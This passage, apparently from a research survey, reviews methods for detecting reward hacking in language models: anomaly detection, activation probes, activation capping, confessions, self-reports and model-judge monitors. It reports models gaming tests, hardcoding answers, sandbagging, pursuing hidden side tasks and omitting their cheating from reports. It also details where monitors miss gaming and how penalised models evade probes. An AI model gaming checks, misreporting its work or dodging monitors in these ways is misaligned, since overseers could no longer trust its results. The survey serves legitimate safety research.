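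The onset of gaming also depends on chance. *SimHack* defines onset as the first training step at which at least half of a model's sampled answers are gaming, and predicts it before training with a simulator fitted to runs of a smaller model. The simulator's typical error for the median onset was 11.3%. Predicting the median onset from five real runs of the same training set-up gave an error of 23.5%, because repeated runs differ so much. A model that gamed more often before training did not necessarily reach the threshold sooner.

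In some runs, a single date cannot separate honest behaviour from cheating. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that could rewrite their own tests. They first tried to cheat and failed, then went back to solving the problems honestly, and later cheated successfully. A developer who took a model from the honest phase as the trusted reference would have been comparing later behaviour with a model that had already tried to cheat.

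## Signals read from a model's internal activity

Two policies can act alike for different reasons, and a monitor that compares only their actions cannot distinguish them. A monitor with access to the network can examine its activations, which in a language model are the several thousand numbers each layer computes for each token. Activations determine the output, so they might show whether the model is solving the task or only producing something that will pass.

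A monitor cannot work out what the designers want from activations alone. The model's parameters and input determine its activations. Both are part of the training record in the theorem of Moya and colleagues, so the theorem applies to activations too. Information about what the designers want has to come from examples. Mechanistic anomaly detection learns the model's normal internal activity from examples of sound behaviour only, and flags departures from it. A probe is trained on labelled examples of both gaming and honest work.

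### The right output for an unusual reason

Paul Christiano described mechanistic anomaly detection in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

In the main example, several cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show. Normally the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. But a robber might swap it for a fake between two frames, or tamper with the cameras. The model may predict this and still correctly predict that the cameras will show a diamond, so a person who sees only the predicted images cannot tell that the diamond will be gone.

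Christiano's plan starts with a set of situations in which people are sure that the diamond really stayed in the vault. The next step is to find an explanation of how the model's computations lead it to predict a diamond in those situations. For each new input, the monitor checks whether that explanation still holds. Let f(x) measure some property of the output, such as how strongly the model predicts a visible diamond, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted situations. For a new input x*, the monitor estimates how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] that explanation accounts for.

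This is different from asking whether the input is unusual, because a model can process an ordinary input in an unusual way, or vice versa. For example, the request for a C compiler was ordinary, but the tests passed for an unusual reason.

Christiano also hoped the method would catch a model that gives honest answers in training only because it expects false ones to be corrected, and then gives false answers after release. Both behaviours might use the same parts of the network, but for different reasons. An alarm would let developers shut the model down and retrain it, although he notes that this may not be enough when even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic.

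The main obstacle was that nobody had an adequate definition of "explanation", and Christiano thought it quite possible that nobody could find explanations for large models. Experiments so far have instead used statistics, such as the distance between a model's activations and those in trusted cases. This is a much weaker test, because activations can change for many reasons unrelated to why the output looks good.

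### Measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the vault example into an experiment. Measurement tampering is a kind of gaming in which a model interferes with several measurements at once, so that they all falsely indicate success.

In four datasets built to test detectors, every input comes with several yes-or-no measurements. In the trusted part, which contains only simple cases, the measurements are always correct. In the untrusted part, some cases are "fake positives", where every measurement indicates success but the real outcome is failure. The detector has the measurements for all cases but no labels showing which untrusted positives are fake. Its score is the AUROC for ranking real positives above fake ones. The measurements alone would score 0.5, because they are identical for both.

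In the simplest dataset, the inputs are short Python programs in which a "robber" and a "protector" alter a list that initially contains a diamond. Three measurements report the hardest item, the shiniest item and the printed contents. In one fake positive, the protector overwrites the code that reports shine and contents, then the robber removes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock.

Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried several ways of finding the real outcome in its activations. One method trains a classifier to distinguish failed tampering, where the measurements contradict each other, from trusted cases, in the hope that successful tampering leaves similar traces. Another separates trusted positives from untrusted positives, in the hope that the fake positives will differ most from the trusted ones. They also trained a model on the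 true outcomes, which gives a rough upper limit on performance.

| Dataset | What a fake positive looks like | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The code removes the diamond and fools the checks | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | The AI plans to deceive the auditors | The search for traces of tampering did best, but was far from perfect |
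| Edited texts | Other edits imitate the one that the measurements look for | The search for traces clearly beat the baselines, but not by enough to approach the limit |
| Function correctness | A wrong function passes every test | No method came close to the limit, and the baselines did better than most of the new methods |

The last dataset is the closest to the coding agent. One of its fake positives is a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first. It passes because the tests only try 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The poor results on this dataset may not carry over to stronger models, because the model used was bad at predicting test results and at judging correctness even when trained on the true answers.

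Roger and colleagues also wrote or generated the tampering in these datasets themselves, so no model learned it in pursuit of reward. The edited texts and the functions include no cases where a failed attempt leaves strong evidence, though failed attempts at real tampering might often leave it.

### Alice and Bob

In a 2023 study, the non-profit research group EleutherAI fine-tuned language models that it called "quirky". The models learned to answer as accurately as they could when a prompt began with "Alice:", and to follow an unreliable rule, which was sometimes right, when it began with "Bob:". A detector learned the normal range of internal activity from easy questions for Alice, and then had to pick out Bob's answers among harder questions. Its average AUROC was 0.95.

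That test was too easy because the name "Bob" never appeared in the reference set, so a detector could get a perfect score just by flagging it. EleutherAI therefore created 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The reference set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names, so every name in the test was new to the detector. With Mistral 7B, a small open model, the best detector that had only normal examples now averaged 0.87, using the Mahalanobis distance from the average normal activation. A detector that also had the unlabelled test questions averaged 0.94 by looking for directions in which activations varied more on those questions than on the reference set.

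The results were much worse with Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model that EleutherAI had held back as a check. The table gives the AUROC for five kinds of question, averaged over many detectors, as reported in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025).

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
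| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama had not properly learned to answer differently for Bob on the hemisphere questions, so there was little for a detector to find. But it had learned this on the population and sentiment questions, and the detectors still performed close to chance. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector worked across all models and tasks, but thought the methods might be good enough for low-stakes uses. EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority.

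One result does support Christiano's idea. When Bob's rule happens to give the right answer, the output is the same as Alice's and only the reason differs. On those questions, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83 with Mistral, compared with 0.79 on questions where Alice and Bob disagree, so the detector did not depend on a wrong answer. But the model also had to learn which names were Bob-like, and the detector may have picked up that classification rather than the faulty rule.

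### The distance between the two clusters

Each answer gives a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the answers for Alice and for Bob form two clusters. Johnston and colleagues found that detectors worked well when the clusters were far apart relative to their spread. For each layer, they measured

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ),

where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the centres of the clusters and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of all the points, added up over all dimensions. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama's clusters were closer together than Mistral's.

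A detector can fail even when the clusters differ clearly in one direction. In an invented example with 100 dimensions, each cluster has a variance of 1 in every dimension, and the centres are 2 apart in one dimension and identical in the other 99. The total variance is 101, so S is 4/101, or about 0.04. The Mahalanobis detector adds up the squared distances from Alice's centre over all 100 dimensions. The sum averages 100 for Alice and 104 for Bob, but its standard deviation across answers is about 14, so the AUROC is only about 0.58. A monitor that used only the dimension where the centres differ would get about 0.92.

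A large distance can also have causes other than the behaviour of interest. In the science questions, the right answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy examples and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. Alice's answers to the hard questions therefore also looked unusual, and the detectors averaged 0.52 with Mistral even though the model had learned to answer differently for Bob.

Johnston and colleagues found that replacing the Mahalanobis distance with other scores helped little. They tried one score based on nearby points and another based on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Across layers and datasets, the results of both scores had a correlation of at least 0.97 with those of the Mahalanobis distance.

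Attribution gave more independent results. It estimates how much the model's answer would change if part of its activity were replaced with an average value, which is closer to Christiano's question about reasons. When Mistral was asked whether one sentence follows from another, an outlier score had an AUROC of 0.96 with attribution and 0.51 with raw activations. But attribution was less accurate overall, and a simple combination of the two did not help.

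### Two kinds of probe

Labelled examples of gaming can show a monitor which direction matters. The simplest probe is the difference in means. If μ_gaming and μ_honest are the average activations for each label, then the probe's direction and its score for a new activation h are

w = μ_gaming − μ_honest, and s(h) = w · h.

Suppose each activation has just two numbers, and the averages are (3, 1) for gaming and (1, 1) for honest work. Then w is (2, 0). The point halfway between the averages scores 4, which can serve as the threshold. A new activation of (2.5, 4) scores 5, so the monitor flags it. Its second number is far from both averages, but this doesn't affect the score because the two averages have the same second number.

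A logistic probe instead adjusts its weights until they predict the labels as well as possible, and gives a probability:

p(gaming | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

With weights of (4, 0) and b = −8, the same activation gets 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. A logistic probe can give less weight to noisy numbers and allow for numbers that vary together. But with thousands of numbers per activation and few examples, it can fit accidental differences between the two groups.

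A probe also needs training examples that resemble the behaviour it is meant to detect. Anthropic had earlier used probes to detect "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Johnston and colleagues adapted the method by training a probe on common misconceptions and correct statements. Their probe was much less effective on quirky models than Anthropic's had been on sleeper agents, with an average AUROC of 0.64 on Mistral. This may be because following a faulty rule does not resemble stating a misconception.

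### A probe trained on two adapters

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (March 2026), Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao tested a logistic probe on three models with seven or eight billion parameters. For each model they trained two adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. They trained one on ordinary instructions and answers and the other on School of Reward Hacks, a collection of answers that exploit the way a task is scored, for example by stuffing in keywords.

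The monitor works in four steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations for each token as a list of features.
2. The monitor puts the features on a common scale and compresses them into fewer numbers.
3. A logistic probe for each of the last four layers estimates the probability that the activations came from the gaming adapter.
4. The monitor averages these probabilities over all tokens and all four layers, and raises an alarm if the result is at least 0.5.

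Wilhelm and colleagues then trained more adapters on mixtures in which 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% of the examples were gaming. The monitor had not been trained on these adapters. They had another language model, GPT-4o, judge whether each answer was gaming, and measured the monitor's accuracy against those judgements. The table gives the F1 scores for answers without written reasoning.

| Share of gaming examples in training | Falcon3 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
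|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

These high scores are hard to interpret without knowing how many answers were gaming. If 80% of an adapter's answers were gaming, a monitor that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.89. The perfect scores in the first row suggest that the measure also counts honest answers that the monitor passes as successes. If so, a monitor that never raised an alarm could score about 0.93 when 5% of answers were gaming. F1 combines misses and false alarms, so the table does not show the rate of either.

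The average alarm probability generally rose with the share of gaming examples, although it levelled off for Qwen. This could help a developer check whether a batch of training data has changed a model. Detecting gaming in a particular answer is a different task, and the probe's training labels recorded only which adapter was running, not whether each answer was gaming.

### Capping activations along a probe's direction

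In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (October 2026), Meek, Cox and colleagues studied a model that games tests without being specially trained to. They collected 103 long sessions in which the open model Qwen3.5-27B worked on programming tasks with contradictory tests from Zhong and colleagues' benchmark. The model gamed the tests in 42 sessions. A second model labelled each sentence-sized segment according to whether Qwen was gaming the tests or explicitly declining to.

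For each label, they took the average activation of the labelled segments in a session and subtracted the average of the session's other segments. Averaging these differences over sessions gave a direction v_g for gaming and v_d for declining. They scaled both to length 1 (written with a hat) and subtracted one from the other:

u ∝ v̂_g − v̂_d.

The score of a token with activation h is u · h. Short spikes in this score predicted that the model was about to write gaming code better than the score's average did. Meek and colleagues therefore used activation capping, which only removes the part of a score that exceeds a threshold τ:

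h′ = h − max(0, u · h − τ) u.

If τ is 2 and a token scores 3.5, the cap moves its activation back by 1.5 along u. If the token scores 1, nothing changes. For comparison, the team pushed every token away from gaming by a fixed amount. They also tried a direction found by optimisation, which made honest sentences more likely and gaming ones less likely. Another version added written rules against gaming to the prompt.

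The table shows results for 30 tasks, each attempted twice. The last column comes from the original versions of the same tasks, which have correct tests.

| Method | Gamed the contradictory tests | Submitted an honest attempt | Solved the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Fixed push of 4 along u | 2% | 88% | 70% |
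| Fixed push of 16 along the optimised direction | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Written rules in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |

The reduction in gaming is large compared with the uncertainty. With 60 attempts, the 90% confidence interval is 18% to 37% for the unchanged model and 0% to 4% where no gaming was observed. Most of the differences in the last column could be due to chance. The written rules did as well as most of the other methods, but adding a user instruction to ignore such rules undid most of their effect.

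The cap also makes false alarms less harmful. A mistaken cap slightly changes a few activations, whereas the user loses work when a monitor stops a session by mistake. The share of original tasks solved, an indirect measure of this harm, hardly changed.

### Gaming, its topic or traces of fine-tuning

A probe can score well by detecting something that merely accompanies gaming in its training examples. Ruling out each such correlate requires a separate control.

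| What the probe might detect | Control |
|---|---|
| The topic, such as talk of tests and cheating | Compare gaming with passages that discuss cheating and reject it |
| Traces of fine-tuning | Compare gaming and honest answers from the same adapter |
| The stage of the work | Compare moments equally close to the next action |
| The difficulty of the task | Compare gaming with honest failures on the same task |

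The probe that Wilhelm and colleagues built is most vulnerable to the second alternative. They ran both adapters on the same prompts, so the prompts' topic cannot explain the result. But the adapters were trained on different kinds of text, and a probe could separate them by style or by any other change that fine-tuning left in the activations. One good control would be a third adapter trained on honest answers to the School of Reward Hacks tasks, written in a similar style. If the probe also flagged that adapter, it would be detecting the fine-tuning. Another would be to measure the AUROC among the answers of a single mixed adapter, because every answer would then carry the same traces of training.

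Meek and colleagues' probe avoids much of this problem because all the activations came from one model with no adapter, and the segments in both groups discuss cheating on the same sort of task. Their study also shows why the stage of the work matters. Gaming and declining both tend to come just before the model acts, and their directions, v_g and v_d, overlapped with a cosine of 0.35. The team built a separate direction for nearness to the next action, using passages that contained neither gaming nor declining. This direction closely matched the part that v_g and v_d shared, which the subtraction removes from u.

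The separation was incomplete. Declining is more closely tied to finishing the task than gaming is, so steering the model away from gaming also makes it more inclined to submit what it has. Some of the reduction in gaming may come from the model giving up sooner. Steering with a direction that only encourages the model to submit would show how much of the reduction this explains.

The direction u also seems to cover trickery in general, not only gaming. A tool that translates directions into words linked it to "trick" and "disguised". Meek and colleagues pushed the model along u while it wrote short stories about people facing an awkward question. The characters lied in about 56% of the stories, compared with 33% without a push and 27% with a push the other way. On School of Reward Hacks tasks outside programming, pushing the model away from u reduced gaming from 42% to 28%. This breadth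 helps the probe transfer to new tasks, but it could also cause false alarms, for example when a user asks for a story about a con artist.

A probe for trickery would probably also miss failures that involve no apparent trickery, such as the database program in *SpecBench*.

### False alarms outside the test set

Meek and colleagues note that companies already use probes in production to detect misuse such as cybercrime, but the available false-alarm rates for gaming come from experiments. Wong, Engels and Nanda report the most recent ones in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (November 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B in three settings where it could earn reward by gaming. It could overwrite the tests in programming tasks, agree with patients' wrong guesses in medical chats, or invent facts in short biographies.

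Each probe's threshold was set to flag 5% of the good answers in a validation set. In the biography setting, the probe caught 68% of the gaming in the dataset it had trained on, but only about 30% of the gaming that emerged as Qwen learned. If 200 of 10,000 answers were gaming and the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, the probe would catch about 60 of the 200 and also flag 490 good answers.

The false-alarm rate might not stay at 5% either, because it depends on what good answers look like where the monitor runs, just as the detection rate depends on what gaming looks like there. Operators can check the false-alarm rate by reading a sample of flagged answers and estimating the total number of good answers. Finding what the probe missed is harder, because somebody has to read answers it did not flag.

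### What happens when training penalises the signal

A developer who has a probe for gaming may want to use it in training by deducting reward whenever it raises an alarm. The model might learn to avoid the penalty by no longer gaming, or by gaming in ways the probe does not flag. In the second case, alarms become rare while the gaming continues, so a lack of alarms is no longer good evidence that the model is not gaming.

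Wong and colleagues' programming task shows what is at stake. A model earns 0.5 points if its code compiles and 3 more if it passes the tests, and it loses 3 points if the monitor flags it. Suppose honest attempts pass 35% of the time, gaming always passes, and the monitor is right 90% of the time in both cases. Then the average rewards are

- honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25
- gaming: 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

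so honest work pays better. With the same false-alarm rate, gaming becomes the better choice once the monitor catches less than 75% of it. At a detection rate of 30%, gaming would earn 2.6.

Each experiment was run ten times with different random seeds. When probes trained on other datasets were used as a simple penalty in the programming task, most runs still ended in gaming, and the trained models solved slightly fewer problems than before training. Simulated monitors with the same or lower accuracy, but purely random errors, worked as well or better. A probe's accuracy before training was therefore a poor predictor of how well it worked as a penalty.

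*Steering RL Training*, an earlier benchmark on the same programming task, had more encouraging results. A probe with only 80% accuracy during training reduced gaming to 0% when used as a penalty. But the benchmark had only three runs per setting, its training was half as long, and its probe had learned from examples of the exploit it was meant to catch. Wong and colleagues also found that a probe trained on that exploit suppressed gaming. In runs with new random seeds, however, the probe's scores drifted about as much as those of the general probes, so they became less reliable even though gaming was rare.

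In the medical chats, a simple probe penalty did not reduce gaming. Wong and colleagues then made the probe more sensitive, used easier problems, and removed flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. Together these changes lowered the gaming rate by about 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography setting, the same approach lowered the rate by only about 9 points. No method in the study fully prevented gaming without some loss of performance.

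Meek and colleagues use their probe only after training has finished, so the model has had no chance to adapt to it. This protection could weaken if developers used the probe's scores to choose which version of a model to release, because they would then favour versions whose gaming the probe misses as well as versions that do not game.

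## Reports of gaming by the model itself or by a second model

To find out how a coding agent got its tests to pass, a developer can ask the agent or have a second language model read the agent's work. Either method produces a written account that can identify the shortcut and its location, whereas a probe gives only a score. The account can also draw on the language model's existing knowledge of the intended task.

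### Confidence and conduct

A model's stated confidence that the tests will pass is different from a report of what it did to pass them. The agent that stored the tests' answers in a lookup table could have said, with perfect calibration, that the tests would almost certainly pass, and never mentioned the table.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, measured how often agents fail to report their own conduct. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, a palindrome checker was supposed to ignore case and punctuation, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". They told the agent to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also said that the task would count as accepted when all tests passed.

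Seven models made 120 attempts each. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, and they reported the contradictory test in 238 of their 240 attempts. The other five models cheated in 467 of 600 attempts, mostly by changing their code to satisfy the contradictory test. Two language models then read each cheating agent's reasoning, code and final report. The table counts only the judgements that both of these models agreed on.

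| Model | Cheating attempts | Explained the conflict clearly | Described the code as following the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 18% | 15% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 36% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 29% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0% | 53% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 84% | 0% |
| All five | 467 | 30% | 22% |

The agents recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 97% of the cheating attempts, so ignorance does not explain the missing disclosures. In many reports, they truthfully stated that all tests passed. In others, they mentioned the special case in neutral terms. GPT-5.6, for instance, called a wrong temperature conversion a "calibration expectation". A keyword search found only 95 reports that disclosed the conflict, while the two judges found 259 that disclosed it at least partly.

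The instructions did not state whether the specification or the tests took priority, so some agents may have treated the tests as authoritative. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence giving the specification priority and asking agents to report any conflict, no model cheated in 280 attempts. The study is therefore better evidence of what agents omit from their reports than of how often they cheat in ordinary work.

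Asking a model directly whether it cheated does not reliably reveal cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the institute's tests of hacking skill, in which every model sometimes broke the rules or went outside the task. When the testers asked about it afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some described it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

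### A separate reward for honesty

Developers can train models to give better reports. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that produces a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. A system message requests it, and it has three parts:

1. A list of the instructions and objectives, explicit and implicit, that the answer should have satisfied.
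2. An analysis of whether the answer satisfied each one.
3. A list of uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls.

A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so confessing to gaming does not reduce the reward obtained by gaming.

An invented example shows why it matters that the confession is rewarded separately from the main answer. Suppose a model has earned 1 point by gaming a task and earns another if the judge accepts its confession. The judge accepts an honest admission 90% of the time and a false denial 50%. With separate rewards, admitting the gaming earns 1.9 points on average and denying it earns 1.5. If an admission cancelled the reward for the main answer, admitting would earn 0.9 and denying would still earn 1.5, so training would favour denying it.

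The scheme can work with an imperfect judge as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more often than false ones. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that this condition usually holds. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the tests. Gaming has a higher expected reward on the task, but a truthful confession may still be the easier way to satisfy the confession judge. A model that hardcoded an answer can point to the line of code, so the judge has to check only one specific claim.

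OpenAI tested this by training a model's answers and confessions against a judge that was bad at counting words. One task asked for a letter with alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its actual length, and the judge became worse at detecting bad answers. The confessions, however, became more accurate under the same judge. By the end of training, the model confessed nearly every time it had broken the word limits.

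This supports the argument when shortcuts are easy to point out, such as false word counts, but supports it less when the judge cannot find the failure itself. If a model reports that a large program meets every requirement, checking the report can be as hard as checking the program. A judge that misses a flaw in the program will reward the false report, as in the proof by Friedl and colleagues that feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee honest answers.

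### Missed and false confessions

OpenAI reports that in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the average probability that the model failed to comply and then did not confess was 4.4%. As worded, this is a share of all cases, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be 22% if the model misbehaved in 20% of cases and 5.5% if it misbehaved in 80%. OpenAI's announcement gives no matching average for false confessions, but it attributes both kinds of error mostly to honest confusion.

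Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer training run. For each test, they gave a judge a definition of the bad behaviour and had it sort the confessions into five categories, from a clear admission to an explicit denial. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because even before training it usually denied the behaviour or did not mention it. When the model had misbehaved, it was often unsure before training and much more likely to report a failed objective afterwards. This could be because the model became more thorough as well as more honest.

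Confessions seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). The model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Most of the apparent misses were borderline cases in which it admitted giving wrong answers but did not explain that it was trying to stay below 50%.

Almost all the misses OpenAI examined came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model had not noticed. This is reassuring about deliberate concealment, but it also means that confessions can miss problems the model is unaware of. For example, the agent that wrote the database program in *SpecBench* might confess nothing if it never realised that the program's separately written routines could not work together.

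A misgeneralised goal could go unreported for a similar reason. The model writes the list of objectives, so an agent that had learned "make the visible tests pass" might list that objective and truthfully report meeting it. Asking for implicit objectives reduces this risk, since a language model can usually infer what a developer wants a compiler to do. Barak and colleagues acknowledge the related risk that a model might answer the confession's questions honestly but leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

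### Admitting errors and reporting during the work

Other researchers have trained models to report on themselves without using a separate reward. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li et al. (2026) fine-tuned a model on 770 examples in which it admitted factual errors. They then gave agents a hidden objective in the system prompt and questioned them about it. Classifying the agents by their answers detected hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98. Without the fine-tuning, the score was 0 because the original model lied. The fine-tuned models also revealed 28% to 100% of the objective's details.

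The transfer from factual errors to hidden objectives is impressive, but the objectives in *Spilling the Beans* were written in the agents' instructions, where the model could read them. A model may be less able to state a goal it learned from its rewards, because that goal isn't written in its instructions.

Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained agents to report their own misbehavior while working. They gave agents a user's task and a hidden side task, and inserted a call to a tool named "report_scheming" beside each action that served the side task. They fine-tuned three models on about 400 pairs of examples each and tested them in 15 new environments, including programming and simulated office work.

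Their main measure multiplies the chance that a hidden side task succeeds by the chance that nobody detects a successful one:

P(undetected success) = P(success) × P(undetected | success).

Training reduced the share of attempts in which the model succeeded without reporting it from 56% to 6% for GPT-4.1, from 33% to 14% for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 41% to 9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These are shares of all attempts, so the miss rate among successful attempts is higher. If the trained GPT-4.1 still succeeded 56% of the time, for example, it would have failed to report about 11% of its successes. The rate of false reports on harmless work was close to zero.

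Self-reports did better than a second copy of GPT-4.1 that watched only the agent's actions. With the threshold set to flag 5% of honest runs, such monitors missed 38% to 46% of the attacks that the agents themselves reported. The difference was largest when each action looked normal on its own, as when an agent kept choosing flights from an expensive airline. The monitor did as well or better when a single action was obviously suspicious, such as downloading malware.

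The trained agents also made reports when nobody had instructed them to misbehave. In one run, an agent called the reporting tool while sending confidential information to a competitor. These experiments concern covert acts against a user or employer, so they do not show how often an agent would report using a lookup table to pass tests if it regarded that as legitimate.

### The suspicion score

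A second model can check an agent that has had no such training. It usually works in three steps:

1. A program gives the monitor a prompt with the task, the agent's work and a definition of gaming. The work may be only the final code, or a full record of actions and reasoning.
2. The monitor lists any suspicious actions and gives a suspicion score, often between 0 and 1.
3. The program raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold such as 0.5.

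The score is only a rating and need not be calibrated.

Reviewing the full record of an attempt can reveal gaming that is not visible in the result, since a correct answer obtained by gaming can be identical to an honest one. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, used GPT-5.6 Sol to review 500 successful attempts at 89 tasks. The judge read the agent's actions along with the task, a reference solution and the output of the automatic checks. It flagged 24 attempts (4.8%), all on ten of the tasks. In eight of these attempts, the agent had read the expected answer in the task's setup files, and in four it had downloaded the benchmark's own solution.

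Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, rely less on a model judge by first tracing where each answer came from. A program looks for the answer's values in the output of commands the agent ran, the files it read, and the text it wrote itself. A model judges only the cases that remain unclear, and it takes a majority of three votes to classify an answer as gamed. The agent's admission of gaming counts as confirmation only if the program has also found a value that the agent neither computed nor read.

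Voting helps if the votes' errors are independent. Suppose one vote catches 70% of gaming and wrongly flags 10% of honest work. A majority of three would catch 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³, or 78%, and wrongly flag 2.8%. But three votes from the same model may repeat the same mistake, just as an ensemble of reward models can share a flaw.

Sediqin and colleagues acknowledge that tracing can miss a made-up value if the agent prints it with a program, because the value then looks computed. The compiler agent got its stored answers by running GCC, so they might also have passed a check that only tested whether commands had produced them.

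### EvilGenie

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared model judges with two simpler methods. The benchmark first appeared in November 2025 and has 154 hard programming-contest problems. The agent works in a folder that contains the problem, the visible tests and the script that runs them, and can edit all of these files. Nine problems are ambiguous because their tests reject valid answers or contradict the problem statement.

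The first method held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and flagged any solution that passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. The second flagged changes to the test files. The third gave a language model the problem and the final code and asked it to classify the solution as gaming, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. A heuristic is a partial method that happens to suit the tests, such as solving small inputs properly and returning 0 for all large ones. A person then reviewed the flagged cases.

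Gabor and colleagues ran three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. Gaming was rare on the 145 clear problems, with one case for Codex, three for Claude Code and one for Gemini CLI. On the nine ambiguous problems, there were four cases for Codex, three for Claude Code and two for Gemini CLI.

The hidden tests flagged 14 solutions across the three agents. On review, seven were gaming and three were heuristics. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, and each failed only one hidden test. Three other heuristic solutions, all by Claude, passed every test. Claude sometimes hardcoded a few answers and still failed other visible tests, so a monitor that examined only successful solutions would have missed that gaming.

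The check for changed files mostly caught harmless behaviour. Gemini deleted the test script in several runs, but only after writing a correct solution, probably because it had learned to clean up its own test files. In another run, Gemini edited the script and removed its time limit. The researchers counted this as gaming, although its solution also passed the original script.

The model judges did better. The table gives the number of errors four of them made on 308 submissions from Codex and Claude.

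| Judge | False alarms, clear problems | Misses, clear problems | False alarms, ambiguous problems | Misses, ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Gabor and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 16.7% for GPT-5 across all the problems. They note that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found the same miss rate and a false-alarm rate of 4.6% on more complex tasks.

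The false-alarm figure is more reliable than the miss rate because a person checked the false alarms. The miss rate is based on only 12 cases of gaming, so two misses are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 45%. The researchers also checked only a sample of the unflagged solutions and assumed that nearly all of them were honest, so gaming that every method missed would not appear in the table.

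### Gaming or honest failure

A monitor that flags every gap between an agent's score and its real progress as gaming will send reviewers many false alarms. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) reports five preregistered studies that tested whether monitors can tell gaming from honest mistakes.

The agent had to match four orders with delivery records, enter the quantity delivered for each, and submit a report. Its visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could game this score by removing required orders from the list or marking an order complete without entering valid evidence.

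A separate program produced the labels by replaying the agent's actions, undoing any such manipulation and recomputing the score. If the score fell, the manipulation had inflated it. Kezendirane illustrates this with three scripted runs on a version with six orders.

| What the agent did | Visible score | Share of orders correct | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered all six orders with mistakes in three, then marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
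| Entered three orders correctly, then marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entered three orders correctly, then removed the other three from the list | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three runs have the same gap between score and progress, but only the second and third are gaming. The labels describe behaviour, so they do not distinguish a shortcut taken deliberately from one taken out of confusion.

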